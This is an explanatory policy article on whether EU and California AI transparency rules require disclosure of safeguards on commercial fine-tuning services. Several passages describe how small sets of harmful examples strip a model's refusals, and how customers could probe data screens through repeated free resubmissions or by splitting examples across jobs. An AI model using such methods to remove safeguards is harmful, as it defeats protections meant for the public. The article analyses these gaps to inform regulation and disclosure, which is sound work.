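# Do AI transparency laws require disclosure of fine-tuning safeguards?

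## What is a fine-tuning service, and what could it disclose about its safeguards?

A fine-tuning service is a hosted service that trains an existing AI model further on a customer's data, then either runs the resulting model for the customer or hands it over. Companies use these services to fit a general model to a narrower job, such as sorting documents or writing in a fixed format. The same process can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and some services run checks meant to prevent that. Since August 2025, transparency duties for AI developers have come into force in the European Union and California. It is unclear whether these duties cover the checks on fine-tuning, because the laws mainly address the company that first trained a model, and a different company often does the fine-tuning.

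### How fine-tuning works, and why refusals suffer

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on a large amount of text. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights through further training. In supervised fine-tuning, the customer supplies requests paired with the desired answers. According to Google Cloud, the training then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the model's predictions and those answers. This takes little data. OpenAI requires at least ten examples and recommends starting with fifty, according to its customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*.

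Refusals are a product of training, so more training can remove them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains its model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a second company that overrides this by modifying the model. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), the probability that a model would open its answer with a refusal was between 0.52 and 0.92 for five models before harmful tuning, and between 0.03 and 0.07 afterwards. Williams and colleagues also mention customers who add risk unintentionally when they improve a model's abilities for a legitimate purpose and the same abilities can do harm.

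### Who takes part

A *developer-run service* is a fine-tuning service run by the company that developed the model. Google runs one, and made supervised tuning of its Gemini 3.8 Flash model generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). OpenAI is closing its service. Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the service closed to organisations new to tuning on 7 May 2026 and to those without recent use of a tuned model on 2 July, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model, so questions about safeguards will remain after the service closes to new jobs.

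A *cloud reseller* licenses another company's closed model and lets customers tune it. On Microsoft's Foundry platform, for example, customers can tune OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, among others (*Customize a model with fine-tuning*). A reseller can keep offering tuning after the developer stops. Microsoft announced that from April 2026 it would be the only provider of tuning for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

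An *open-weight tuning host* tunes and serves models whose weights others have published. Foundry fits this description too, since Microsoft also lists Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-32B and Ministral-3B for tuning. One company can therefore hold two roles, depending on which model the customer picks. The open models that Google Cloud tunes include its own Gemma 4 family (Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*), so for those models the host is also the developer.

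A *model repository*, such as Hugging Face, stores models that people upload and anyone can download. The experiments in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) used models that other research groups had released there. Anyone who downloads a model can tune it on their own machines, without going through a fine-tuning service.

The *tuning customer* supplies the data and orders the tuning. One example is Docusign, which Microsoft said at its 2025 Ignite conference had tuned the models behind its document management system and cut its cost per document by more than half.

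### The safeguards and a useful account of each

Fine-tuning safeguards are the measures a service takes against harmful tuning. A service can vet its customers, limit which models they may tune, screen the training data, test the tuned model and monitor its use. Companies already describe parts of these safeguards in their technical manuals, apparently mainly because customers want to know why a tuning job failed. As a result, the manuals cover error messages better than they cover how well the checks work.

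Vetting leaves the least public evidence. Microsoft (2026) announced in May that Foundry customers need approval to train GPT-5 with reinforcement fine-tuning, a method that rewards good answers instead of supplying them. The announcement does not include the criteria for approval, which may have as much to do with capacity as with safety. A useful disclosure would set out what the company checks (legal identity, line of business, intended use), what share of applicants it rejects, and whether it reviews approved customers again when their purpose changes.

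It is easy to see which models a service lets customers fine-tune, but hard to tell why it excludes others. Google opened tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash the same month it released the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and Google Cloud's entries for those newer models do not list tuning. OpenAI offers supervised tuning only for the GPT-4.1 family. If the intention is safety, withholding the strongest models from tuning is about as effective a safeguard as a service can have. But the limits alone do not show whether the company held a model back after a safety assessment, or what would have to change for it to open that model to tuning.

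More is publicly known about how services screen training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, a manual written when GPT-4o was the company's most advanced tunable model, describes an automatic check of the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the check finds content above a set severity, the job fails before training starts, the customer is not charged, and a message lists the categories detected. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) quotes one such message, which gave the harm type as violence and the count as 70. Deleting those examples would not have solved the problem, because Ayala's organisation needed them to train a classifier.

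In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that OpenAI had rejected a fine-tuning file for the GPT-4.1 models, although the same file had passed for GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's own moderation model had flagged nothing in it. This is only the user's account, and they may have overlooked something. Still, the complaint suggests that a customer can infer little about the screening rule from a rejection.

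A useful disclosure about screening would state what share of uploaded datasets the service screens and whether it checks every line or only a sample. It would report how often the screening rejects harmless files and accepts harmful ones, measured on files with known contents. It would also say whether a customer can edit and resubmit a rejected file without limit, whether a person reviews it, and whether repeated failures count against the account. Microsoft's rejection message invites the customer to fix the data and try again. Honest customers need that option, but because rejected jobs are free, dishonest customers can keep resubmitting files to find out what the screening allows, unless Microsoft also tracks repeated rejections, which its manual does not mention.

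A useful disclosure would also state how many harmful examples the screen allows. OpenAI's rejection message in the forum thread refers to "too many examples" that violate its policies. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), ten harmful examples were enough to push the refusal rate of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, below 0.30. A screen that allows a handful of harmful examples may therefore allow as many as an attacker needs, at least with models of that size.

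Both companies test the tuned model after training. OpenAI assesses each model in 13 categories, blocks deployment if too many answers in any category fail, and tells the customer which categories failed. Its guide does not give the pass thresholds. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the tuned model and applies the same four harm categories that it uses for the data. Neither company has a separate category for chemical or biological weapons, though OpenAI's "illicit" category, which covers instructions for illicit acts, could include some of that content. A model can therefore pass every listed test and still have lost the refusals that concern a law on catastrophic risk.

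A useful account of these tests would include the thresholds, the number of test prompts, the score of the same model before tuning, and the share of jobs that fail. Some of this information may not exist. Microsoft writes that it keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable, and does not store training data in connection with the evaluation. This protects the customer's privacy, but it also means nobody can later tell from those records how narrowly a model passed.

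Monitoring covers what happens once the tuned model is in use. Since 11 November 2026, resellers and other businesses that call Gemini have been able to attach an anonymous identifier for each end user, so that Google Cloud can trace a policy violation to one person without having to act against a whole project. A disclosure on monitoring should specify whether tuned models run behind the same filters as untuned ones, and how many customers have permission to loosen those filters. Some customers do have permission, since Ayala wrote that the organisation already had approval to modify the content filters on deployed models. The disclosure should also specify whether customers can take the tuned weights away, because the service's monitoring ends at that point.

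### Four readers

How much of this a company can sensibly disclose depends on who will read it. The public includes would-be attackers as well as researchers and journalists, so rejection rates and a description of the method are more suitable for publication than exact thresholds. A regulator can receive the thresholds in confidence and compare services. Business customers mostly need to know what the service has tested and what it has left to them. Williams and colleagues point out that companies that modify a model may be unable to identify the risks they create if they lack information about the original model. An auditor, an outside examiner with access to internal records, can check whether a company's account of its safeguards is true. Without an audit, customers and the public have to take that account on trust.

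A duty to inform one of these readers does not extend to the others, and the EU AI Act already sets separate duties for several of them. As the European Commission explains, the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one able to do a wide range of tasks) must give technical documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, when the office requests it. Companies that build the model into their own products receive a separate set of documents without having to ask, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Even a full account of a company's screening, given to the AI Office, would not by itself inform the company's customers.

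### Counting training compute

The laws also sort models by size, and they measure size by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, essentially its weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on, each a little shorter than an average English word. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four more operations.

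The European Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model is training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video. According to the Commission, this much compute is typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. Such a model reaches the threshold after an estimated 17 trillion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens uses about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is far above the general-purpose threshold but below 10^25 FLOP, above which the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk and gives its provider extra duties.

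Tuning adds almost nothing to these totals. Microsoft requires each training file to be smaller than 512 megabytes, which at roughly four bytes per token allows some 130 million tokens. One pass of such a file through the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 5.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute. That is far below the Commission's threshold, under which a customer who modifies a model becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the original compute. Compute is also a poor guide to the loss of refusals, since ten examples can be enough to cause it and training on them takes almost no compute.

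### The laws and their dates

The table sets out the main EU instruments and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. A "provider" under the AI Act is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. These rules all apply to model developers in some sense. A reseller, host, repository or tuning customer is covered only if it meets one of the definitions.

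| Law or instrument | Dates | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose AI models | In application since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement, including fines, from 2 August 2026; models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | Providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market |
| EU AI Act, extra duties for systemic-risk models | As above | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP, or of models that the Commission designates |
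| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | July 2025 | Providers that choose to sign it |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, which train a model with more than 10^26 operations; further duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million |

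## What must every provider of a general-purpose model document under the EU AI Act?

Article 53 of the AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model four duties, none of which mentions safeguards on customer fine-tuning. A provider can meet all four without disclosing how it screens a customer's data or tests a tuned model. Customers who build products on a model may still get some of this information by asking, though only some providers have promised to answer.

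### The four duties and their readers

Under Article 53(1)(a), the provider must draw up technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluations. The AI Office and national authorities can read this documentation on request. Annex XI to the Act lists the minimum contents, which according to the European Commission include the model's architecture, its training process and data, and the computing resources and energy used. The list applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*), so the provider of a small model can presumably write less.

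Article 53(1)(b) covers the documentation that the provider must give, without being asked, to downstream providers, the companies that build and offer AI systems based on the model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents, which are mostly practical: the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy and licence, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the tools for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The documentation must also give downstream providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. This general requirement could cover information about tuning more readily than any item on the list, because a tendency to stop refusing harmful requests after tuning is arguably a limitation. The provider can still withhold trade secrets.

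Article 53(1)(c) requires the provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but not to publish it. Earlier drafts of the Code of Practice would have required signatories to publish information about their policy. According to COMMUNIA (2025), the third draft only encouraged them to publish a summary, and the final Code kept this weaker version.

The public gets only the summary of training content in Article 53(1)(d).

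The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of the AI Act but left all four duties unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, shows no amendments to this article.

### The Model Documentation Form

The Transparency Chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, from a working group led by Oliver and Bommasani, includes a form that covers Annex XII and the part of Annex XI that applies to all providers. Signatories can use another format, but they must document everything in the form, update the documentation when the model changes, and keep old versions for ten years after the model goes on the market.

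Each field has tick boxes for the intended readers. The table lists the fields that come nearest to fine-tuning safeguards.

| Field | What the provider enters | AI Office and national authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution channels | How customers can reach the model, and the level of access they get | Yes | Only a list of channels, without the level of access |
| Acceptable use policy | A link or copy, or a statement that none exists | Yes | Yes |
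| Intended uses | Uses that the provider intends, or those it restricts | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means for integration | Instructions, infrastructure and tools for building the model into a system | No | Yes |
| Model dependencies | The original model, if this one is a modified version | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the training process | Main training stages, methods and design choices | Yes | No |
| Data curation | How the provider cleaned and processed its data | Yes | Yes |
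| Measures to detect unsuitable data | How the provider looked for illegal content and other unsuitable material | Yes | No |

No field in the form covers safeguards on customer tuning. Under distribution channels, the form gives "weights-level access" and "black-box access" as examples of access levels. With black-box access, a customer sends requests and receives answers without seeing the weights. Neither term fits a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service well, because that customer can change weights it never sees. A careful provider might add that it offers tuning, and an official might then ask about the safeguards. But the form has no separate entry for tuning, and downstream providers do not receive the information about access levels.

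The acceptable use policy may forbid customers from tuning a model for harmful purposes, but it does not explain how the provider finds customers who break the rules, or how often it succeeds. The integration field has a similar limit. A provider could use the recommended 100 words to explain how to submit a tuning job, but the field is meant to help customers get the model working.

When a model was made by tuning another model, the provider names the original model as a dependency. A downstream provider then learns that model B comes from model A, but not whether B still refuses the requests that A refused.

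The entry on the training process could reveal more, because a provider could explain there how it taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. The form's example describes a model that first learns to predict text and is then trained on human preferences to align it with human values. However, the form recommends 400 words for the entire training process, and nothing requires the provider to discuss whether the refusals survive further training. Downstream providers, who might tune the model next, do not receive this entry.

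Data screening is the safeguard that most closely matches a field in the documentation, the one on unsuitable data. In it, the provider describes how it looked for child sexual abuse material, other illegal content, unlawfully processed personal data and the like. But the field covers the data used to build the model. A provider could mention that it runs the same filter over customers' uploads, but one that doesn't filter them could complete the field correctly without saying so.

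The form also has no field for the results of the model's evaluation, although Article 53(1)(a) expressly requires the documentation to include them. Someone measuring how far tuning weakens a model's safeguards would need to know how often the original model refuses, which the form does not record. Providers of systemic-risk models report their evaluations separately, under the Code's Safety and Security Chapter.

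Signatories also commit to giving the AI Office information beyond the form that it needs for its tasks, and this could include information about tuning safeguards. The Office would have to state the legal basis and purpose of its request. That may be difficult for an ordinary general-purpose model, since Article 53 does not require the provider to have any safeguards on tuning. Article 53(6) also lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops, so it could add an item on fine-tuning without new legislation.

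### Asking the provider for more

Under Measure 1.2 of the Transparency Chapter, signatories commit to answering further questions from downstream providers. They publish contact details for these requests and must reply within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. A question qualifies if the downstream provider needs the answer to understand the capabilities and limitations of the general-purpose model that matter for its system, and to comply with its duties under the AI Act. Signatories can protect their intellectual property and confidential business information.

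The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that have not signed the Transparency Chapter must still give downstream providers the documentation required by Article 53(1)(b), unless an exemption applies, but they have not promised to answer requests within 14 days. They must also use other means to show the AI Office how they comply. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission warns that companies that do not follow a code may receive more requests for information, including about modifications to their models.

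Suppose a software company wants to sell European websites a tool that detects threats in online messages. It tries to fine-tune a model through a service run by the model's developer, which has signed the Transparency Chapter. The training file is full of threats, so the service rejects it. The company asks the developer which content the screening blocks, how strict the thresholds are, and whether the model still refuses dangerous requests after tuning.

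The company is entitled to ask, because it is building the model into a system that it will sell. Its questions about screening are harder to fit under Measure 1.2, which covers information about the model, because the screening is part of the service around the model. The developer could reply that the company can understand what the model does without knowing how the service filters uploads. The company could answer that the screening determines what it can teach the model, so for its purposes the screening is one of the model's limitations. The argument is reasonable, but the wording favors the developer because it refers to the limitations of "the general-purpose AI model", not those of a service for modifying it.

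The question about refusals is more likely to succeed. If tuning weakens the model's refusals, someone with access to the tool may be able to make it produce harmful content, which is part of how the model behaves inside the company's product. If the developer has already measured how well the model keeps refusing after tuning, it would have trouble explaining why a company about to sell a tuned version does not need to know, though it might object that the tuned version is no longer the model it documented.

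Even then, on a strict reading of Measure 1.2, the company must also need the information to comply with its own duties, because the measure joins its two purposes with "and". This would be easier to show for a system that the Act classes as high-risk, such as one that ranks job applicants, because the Act requires the risks of these systems to be managed. A company whose tool flags threatening messages may have few duties, and the developer could refuse its request for that reason.

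The request for exact thresholds is the weakest. The developer can treat them as confidential business information and has a good security reason to keep them from spreading. The Code binds downstream providers to confidentiality, which weakens the objection somewhat. The company would probably receive a description of the blocked categories, which services often publish in their manuals anyway. It might learn something about refusals after tuning, but it probably would not get the thresholds or the screening's error rates.

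If the developer refuses to answer, the company can complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) of the Act. The complaint must give reasons and allege an infringement of the Act, so a breach of the voluntary Code is not enough on its own. The company would have to argue that without the answer, it lacks the understanding of the model that Article 53(1)(b) entitles it to. The complaint could still draw attention to a breach of the Code, because under the Commission's guidelines, enforcement against companies that follow the Code focuses on their adherence to it.

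A customer that only uses a tuned model is in a weaker position. For example, an accountancy firm might tune the same model to write letters in its house style, for staff to use on the developer's website. Like the software company, the firm supplied training data and could accidentally weaken the model's refusals. But it has not built an AI system, so it is not a downstream provider and must rely on its contract and the public manuals instead of Measure 1.2.

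The difference between these customers can be small. SpringLex's *Article 53 Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* defines a provider to include anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even free of charge. If the accountancy firm built its own letter-writing application around the tuned model, it might qualify without selling anything. A firm that wants answers therefore has a reason to describe its project as an AI system when it writes to the developer, if that is accurate.

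### The exemption for open models

Many of the models that customers tune are open-weight, and some of their providers have to document much less. Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for authorities and documentation for downstream providers. Measure 1.2 does not apply to them either, so their customers cannot use the 14-day request. The exemption applies only if the licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It never covers systemic-risk models.

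To qualify for the exemption, a provider that publishes its model's weights must also use a sufficiently open licence. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use, forbids redistribution, or requires a further licence once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider can restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not unfairly single out particular groups. It can also verify who downloads the model. A provider can therefore take some precautions against harmful fine-tuning without losing the exemption, but it does not have to.

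The provider must not charge for the model either. The exemption does not apply if the provider makes companies pay for commercial use or offers the model only on its own paid platform. The provider may sell optional services alongside a freely available model, so a developer that publishes its weights and also sells hosted tuning seems able to keep the exemption. Google's tuning of its open Gemma 4 models could be an example if the licence meets the conditions.

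The guidelines, following recital 102 of the Act, justify the exemption on the grounds that a provider that publishes all this is already highly transparent. This is largely right for the model itself. A researcher can download the weights, tune them on harmful examples and measure how the model's refusals change, which reveals more than most documentation would. The argument fails for a fine-tuning service, because the weights do not show how the service screens files, which customers it rejects or how it tests the tuned model.

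Providers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content. The guidelines explain that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or about compliance with copyright law.

### Customer data in the public summary

Providers must write the public summary of training content on the European Commission's template. The *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for what the summary contains. The provider identifies the model, describes its data sources, and explains certain data-processing steps. The Commission wants the summary to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, which might at first seem to include files that customers upload.

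The training-data summary almost certainly does not have to cover files that customers supply to fine-tune a model. The summary describes the data used to train the model that the provider puts on the market, and a customer's file normally trains only that customer's version. The template's section on user data also excludes "customer data to fine-tune models for specific purposes", although that exclusion alone might still leave such data in the template's final category for other sources. If a provider used customers' files to train its general model, the exclusion would no longer apply, because the provider would be using the data for its own purposes.

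Even if the summary covered customer data, it would reveal little about safeguards, because it is mainly about where data comes from. In the most relevant section, the provider describes how it kept illegal content out of its training data. The template mentions blacklists, keywords and automated classifiers, which a service could also use to screen customer uploads, but the provider only has to describe their use on its own data. Illegal content is also too narrow a category, because a file of dangerous questions with helpful answers could weaken a model's refusals even if the file were legal to possess.

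When a provider trains its own model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. A customer that modifies a model heavily enough to become a provider publishes its own summary, limited to the data it used for the modification.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five public summaries as of 12 January 2026, months after the duty to publish them began. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models. The AI Office could not yet penalise anyone. The European Commission says a provider that fails to publish a summary now risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

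## What must providers of the most capable models report about fine-tuning attacks?

If they have signed the Safety and Security Chapter of the Code of Practice, providers of systemic-risk models must report much more about fine-tuning than other providers. They must test whether their safeguards withstand fine-tuning attacks, in which someone deliberately tunes a model to remove its refusals. They must also describe those safeguards and their limits to the AI Office. The public gets a summary at most, and the Chapter does not require providers to tell business customers anything. It is also unclear whether the provider's report must cover models that customers tune.

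### Article 55 and the Code

Article 55(1) of the AI Act places extra duties on providers of systemic-risk models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, they must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission is reviewing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the providers covered could change.

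None of these duties mentions fine-tuning. A provider could argue that adversarial testing means only trying to trick the model with cleverly worded requests. That argument would be hard to defend for a model that customers can fine-tune, since fine-tuning is a well-known way to remove refusals, but Article 55 does not settle whether the testing must cover it.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is more specific. It twice names fine-tuning attacks as an example of adversarial pressure, alongside jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model answers something it would normally refuse. Measure 5.1 requires a provider's safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust" under such pressure, taking into account how the provider releases and distributes the model.

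A provider's release strategy largely determines what it must do about fine-tuning. If a provider keeps the weights private and offers no fine-tuning, an attacker would have to steal the weights first, and the Chapter covers theft separately under security. A provider that runs its own fine-tuning service has to expect that some customers will upload harmful files. A provider that publishes the weights cannot screen anyone's files, so it needs a model that stays safe after fine-tuning or one that never had dangerous knowledge.

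The Chapter does not define "sufficiently robust" with a number. It gives examples of mitigations, including filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, and limiting access to vetted users. These resemble the safeguards that fine-tuning services already use, but none of the examples mentions customers' training files. Providers can also choose other measures, such as not offering fine-tuning at all.

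The mitigations have to address only systemic risks. The Chapter specifies four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those from hateful or illegal content, but they have to mitigate these only if they are systemic. A provider that ran only checks like Microsoft's, which have no separate category for chemical or biological weapons, would have little to report about most of the four.

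### Testing against fine-tuning attacks

Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test how well their safety mitigations work, including under fine-tuning attacks. The more a provider relies on a mitigation to conclude that the model's risk is acceptable, the more thorough the tests must be. If a provider can show that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons even when it answers every question, a brief test of the model's refusals might be enough, because losing them would change little. If only refusals stop the model from giving useful help, the provider must test thoroughly whether fine-tuning removes them.

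Providers must also find out what a model can do at its best before they judge how dangerous it is, a process the Chapter calls model elicitation. Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning as one technique and requires providers to at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model. The Model Report then compares the risk with all mitigations in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. The difference is roughly what an attacker could gain by removing every safeguard. The tests under Appendix 3.3 also matter because this comparison does not show how difficult the safeguards are to remove.

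The Chapter does not specify how to simulate a fine-tuning attack, including the number of harmful examples, the attacker's budget, or whether testers must use the same service as customers. These choices can determine the result. If a provider tunes the model directly on its own machines, it learns how durable the refusals are, but not whether its screening would have stopped the training file. Testing only through the customer service also tests the screening, but may miss an attacker who spreads harmful examples across several jobs. A useful test would use both methods, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why a provider had used only one.

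The term "adversarial pressure" does not cover customers who accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which makes this risk easier to overlook than a deliberate attack. But the appendix requires providers to consider how far their mitigations work as planned, so a careful provider would also fine-tune its model on ordinary business data and check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

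### What the AI Office receives

A signatory reports its findings in a Model Report, which it normally gives the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. Measure 7.3 requires the report to describe all of the signatory's safety mitigations, how they meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations. Measure 5.1 mentions fine-tuning attacks, so a signatory that offers tuning can hardly explain how it complies without discussing those attacks.

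Providers probably have to report that they screen customers' files if they rely on this screening to keep systemic risk acceptable. If the screening only enforces a policy against, say, sexual content, the provider could leave it out on the grounds that it does not mitigate a systemic risk. The AI Office would then not learn from the report that the service does not screen for weapons-related content, unless the provider listed this as a limitation.

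The report also includes all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, a description of how the provider ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The provider must list the topics on which the model should refuse, and the foreseeable conditions under which its risk would no longer be acceptable. From this, the AI Office would learn much of what the public manuals omit about tests on tuned models. But the Chapter does not specifically require providers to report what share of tuning jobs a service rejects, or how often its screening makes mistakes. Providers may redact the report only where national security law requires it, and small and medium-sized companies may include less detail.

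Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep a detailed description of their mitigations and evaluations, which the AI Office can request for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. Exact screening thresholds are more likely to appear in this description than in the Model Report. Signatories must also record key risk management decisions. If a company withheld its strongest model from tuning for safety reasons, the AI Office could therefore ask for its unpublished reasoning.

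When an attack causes serious harm, the provider must report the incident. The deadline for the initial report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. That report describes the harm and the events that led to it. The provider has until 60 days after resolving the incident to submit its analysis of the cause, including any mitigations that the attacker circumvented.

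Providers do not have to file an incident report for an attack that causes no serious harm. If a researcher used a commercial fine-tuning service to remove a model's refusals and told the provider, this would at most be what Samwald and colleagues call a near miss. The AI Office would probably learn of it only through an update to the Model Report, and only if it cast serious doubt on the provider's conclusion that the risk was acceptable.

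### How much reaches the public

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their Frameworks, which set out how they manage systemic risk in general, and of their Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The Chapter does not explain when publication is necessary, and the provider is the first to judge whether it is.

A provider could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report. But resellers that offer tuning of the model and researchers who look for weaknesses in it help contain the risk, and they need some information to do so. The Chapter also requires signatories to interpret every measure in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Together, these points are a good argument for publishing something about tuning safeguards when other companies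 also tune the model, though a weaker one if the provider runs the only tuning service.

If a provider publishes a summary of its Model Report, the summary must describe the risk assessment results and the mitigations at a high level. The provider can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would make the mitigations less effective. A statement that the company screens training files and tests tuned models for dangerous capabilities might well be enough. The provider could withhold the exact thresholds, and also the share of fine-tuning jobs it rejects, on the grounds that this share is commercially sensitive.

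Business customers have no separate right to information under the Chapter. Its introductory recitals encourage providers to cooperate with licensees and companies that modify their models, possibly by agreeing to share information, but no measure commits providers to do so. A customer that qualifies as a downstream provider can still ask questions under the Transparency Chapter.

Outside researchers may tell the public more than the summaries do. Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of their models on the market, and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safety mitigations. The evaluators can publish their findings, and the provider generally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The measure does not require access to the fine-tuning service, so an evaluator might be able to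 show what the model does without refusals, but not whether a customer could fine-tune it to stop refusing.

### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

If a model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which the Chapter calls the safe reference model, the provider does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report or involve outside evaluators before or after release. The provider must still give the AI Office a Model Report and justify using the exemption in it.

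To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The provider must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause harm, or know of any difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have passed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Chapter was published in July 2025, and there must be no other good reason to doubt that its risks are acceptable.

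These conditions make the exemption especially relevant to fine-tuning. Companies often allow customers to fine-tune smaller or older models but not their strongest ones, and a smaller model is more likely to score no higher than an earlier one. The public could therefore learn the least about the models that customers can fine-tune.

Besides meeting the condition on benchmark scores, the provider must compare the models' safety mitigations and their affordances, meaning what a model's setup and surroundings allow it or its users to do. If customers could never tune the reference model but can tune the new one, the provider has to explain why this does not materially increase the risk. That would be hard if the reference model was safe mainly because it refused harmful requests. The comparison would be much easier if both models were open to tuning under the same safeguards. A model from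 before July 2025 could then serve as the reference, even though its provider may never have reported on its tuning safeguards.

### Is a customer's tuned model a version of the provider's model?

The Model Report covers a "model", so its required contents depend on whether that word includes copies that customers have fine-tuned. The Chapter's glossary suggests it does. One model can have many versions, "such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes", and for risk assessment the word generally covers all versions that together create the systemic risk. These include versions of the most advanced model with few or no safety mitigations. A copy of that model fits this description if a customer has tuned it to stop refusing requests. The wording is not limited to versions that developers build for internal testing, though the drafters may have had those in mind.

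The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models make the answer less certain. Under paragraph 23, all later development by the provider or on its behalf is part of the same model's lifecycle, but "different considerations apply if another actor modifies the model". With a hosted service, it is unclear who modifies the model, because the customer supplies the data and orders the job while the service runs the training.

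A footnote in the guidelines leaves this situation to case-by-case assessment. It adds that control over the weights may be an important factor, and gives fine-tuning through an API (an interface through which software sends requests to a service) as an example. When the developer runs the service and customers never receive the weights, this favours treating the provider as the modifier. The tuned copy would then be another version of the provider's model.

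Providers have reasonable arguments against this. The developer runs the tuning job on the customer's behalf, the reverse of the arrangement in paragraph 23. It does not choose the purpose, and for privacy reasons it may not keep the data. Reporting could also be impractical, because Measure 7.1 requires the Model Report to describe the versions on the market or in use, and a large service may host thousands of private tuned models.

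The glossary weakens the practical objection because it addresses the risk from all versions in aggregate and lets the meaning of "model" vary with context. A provider could therefore describe its customers' models as a group. It could state which kinds of tuning it allows and which safeguards apply, then report how a sample of deliberately tuned models behaved in its tests.

The one-third rule also supports including tuned models. The European Commission justifies the rule partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller modifications, which include practically every fine-tuning job on a commercial service. If the provider were not responsible for small modifications either, nobody would have to assess their systemic risk.

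A customer's tuned model probably counts as a version of the provider's model if the provider runs the service and keeps the weights, but probably not if the weights have left the provider's control. Neither document settles this. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Signatory Taskforce may be a more practical route to an answer. It is a group of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, that the European Commission says exists to help ensure the Code is applied coherently.

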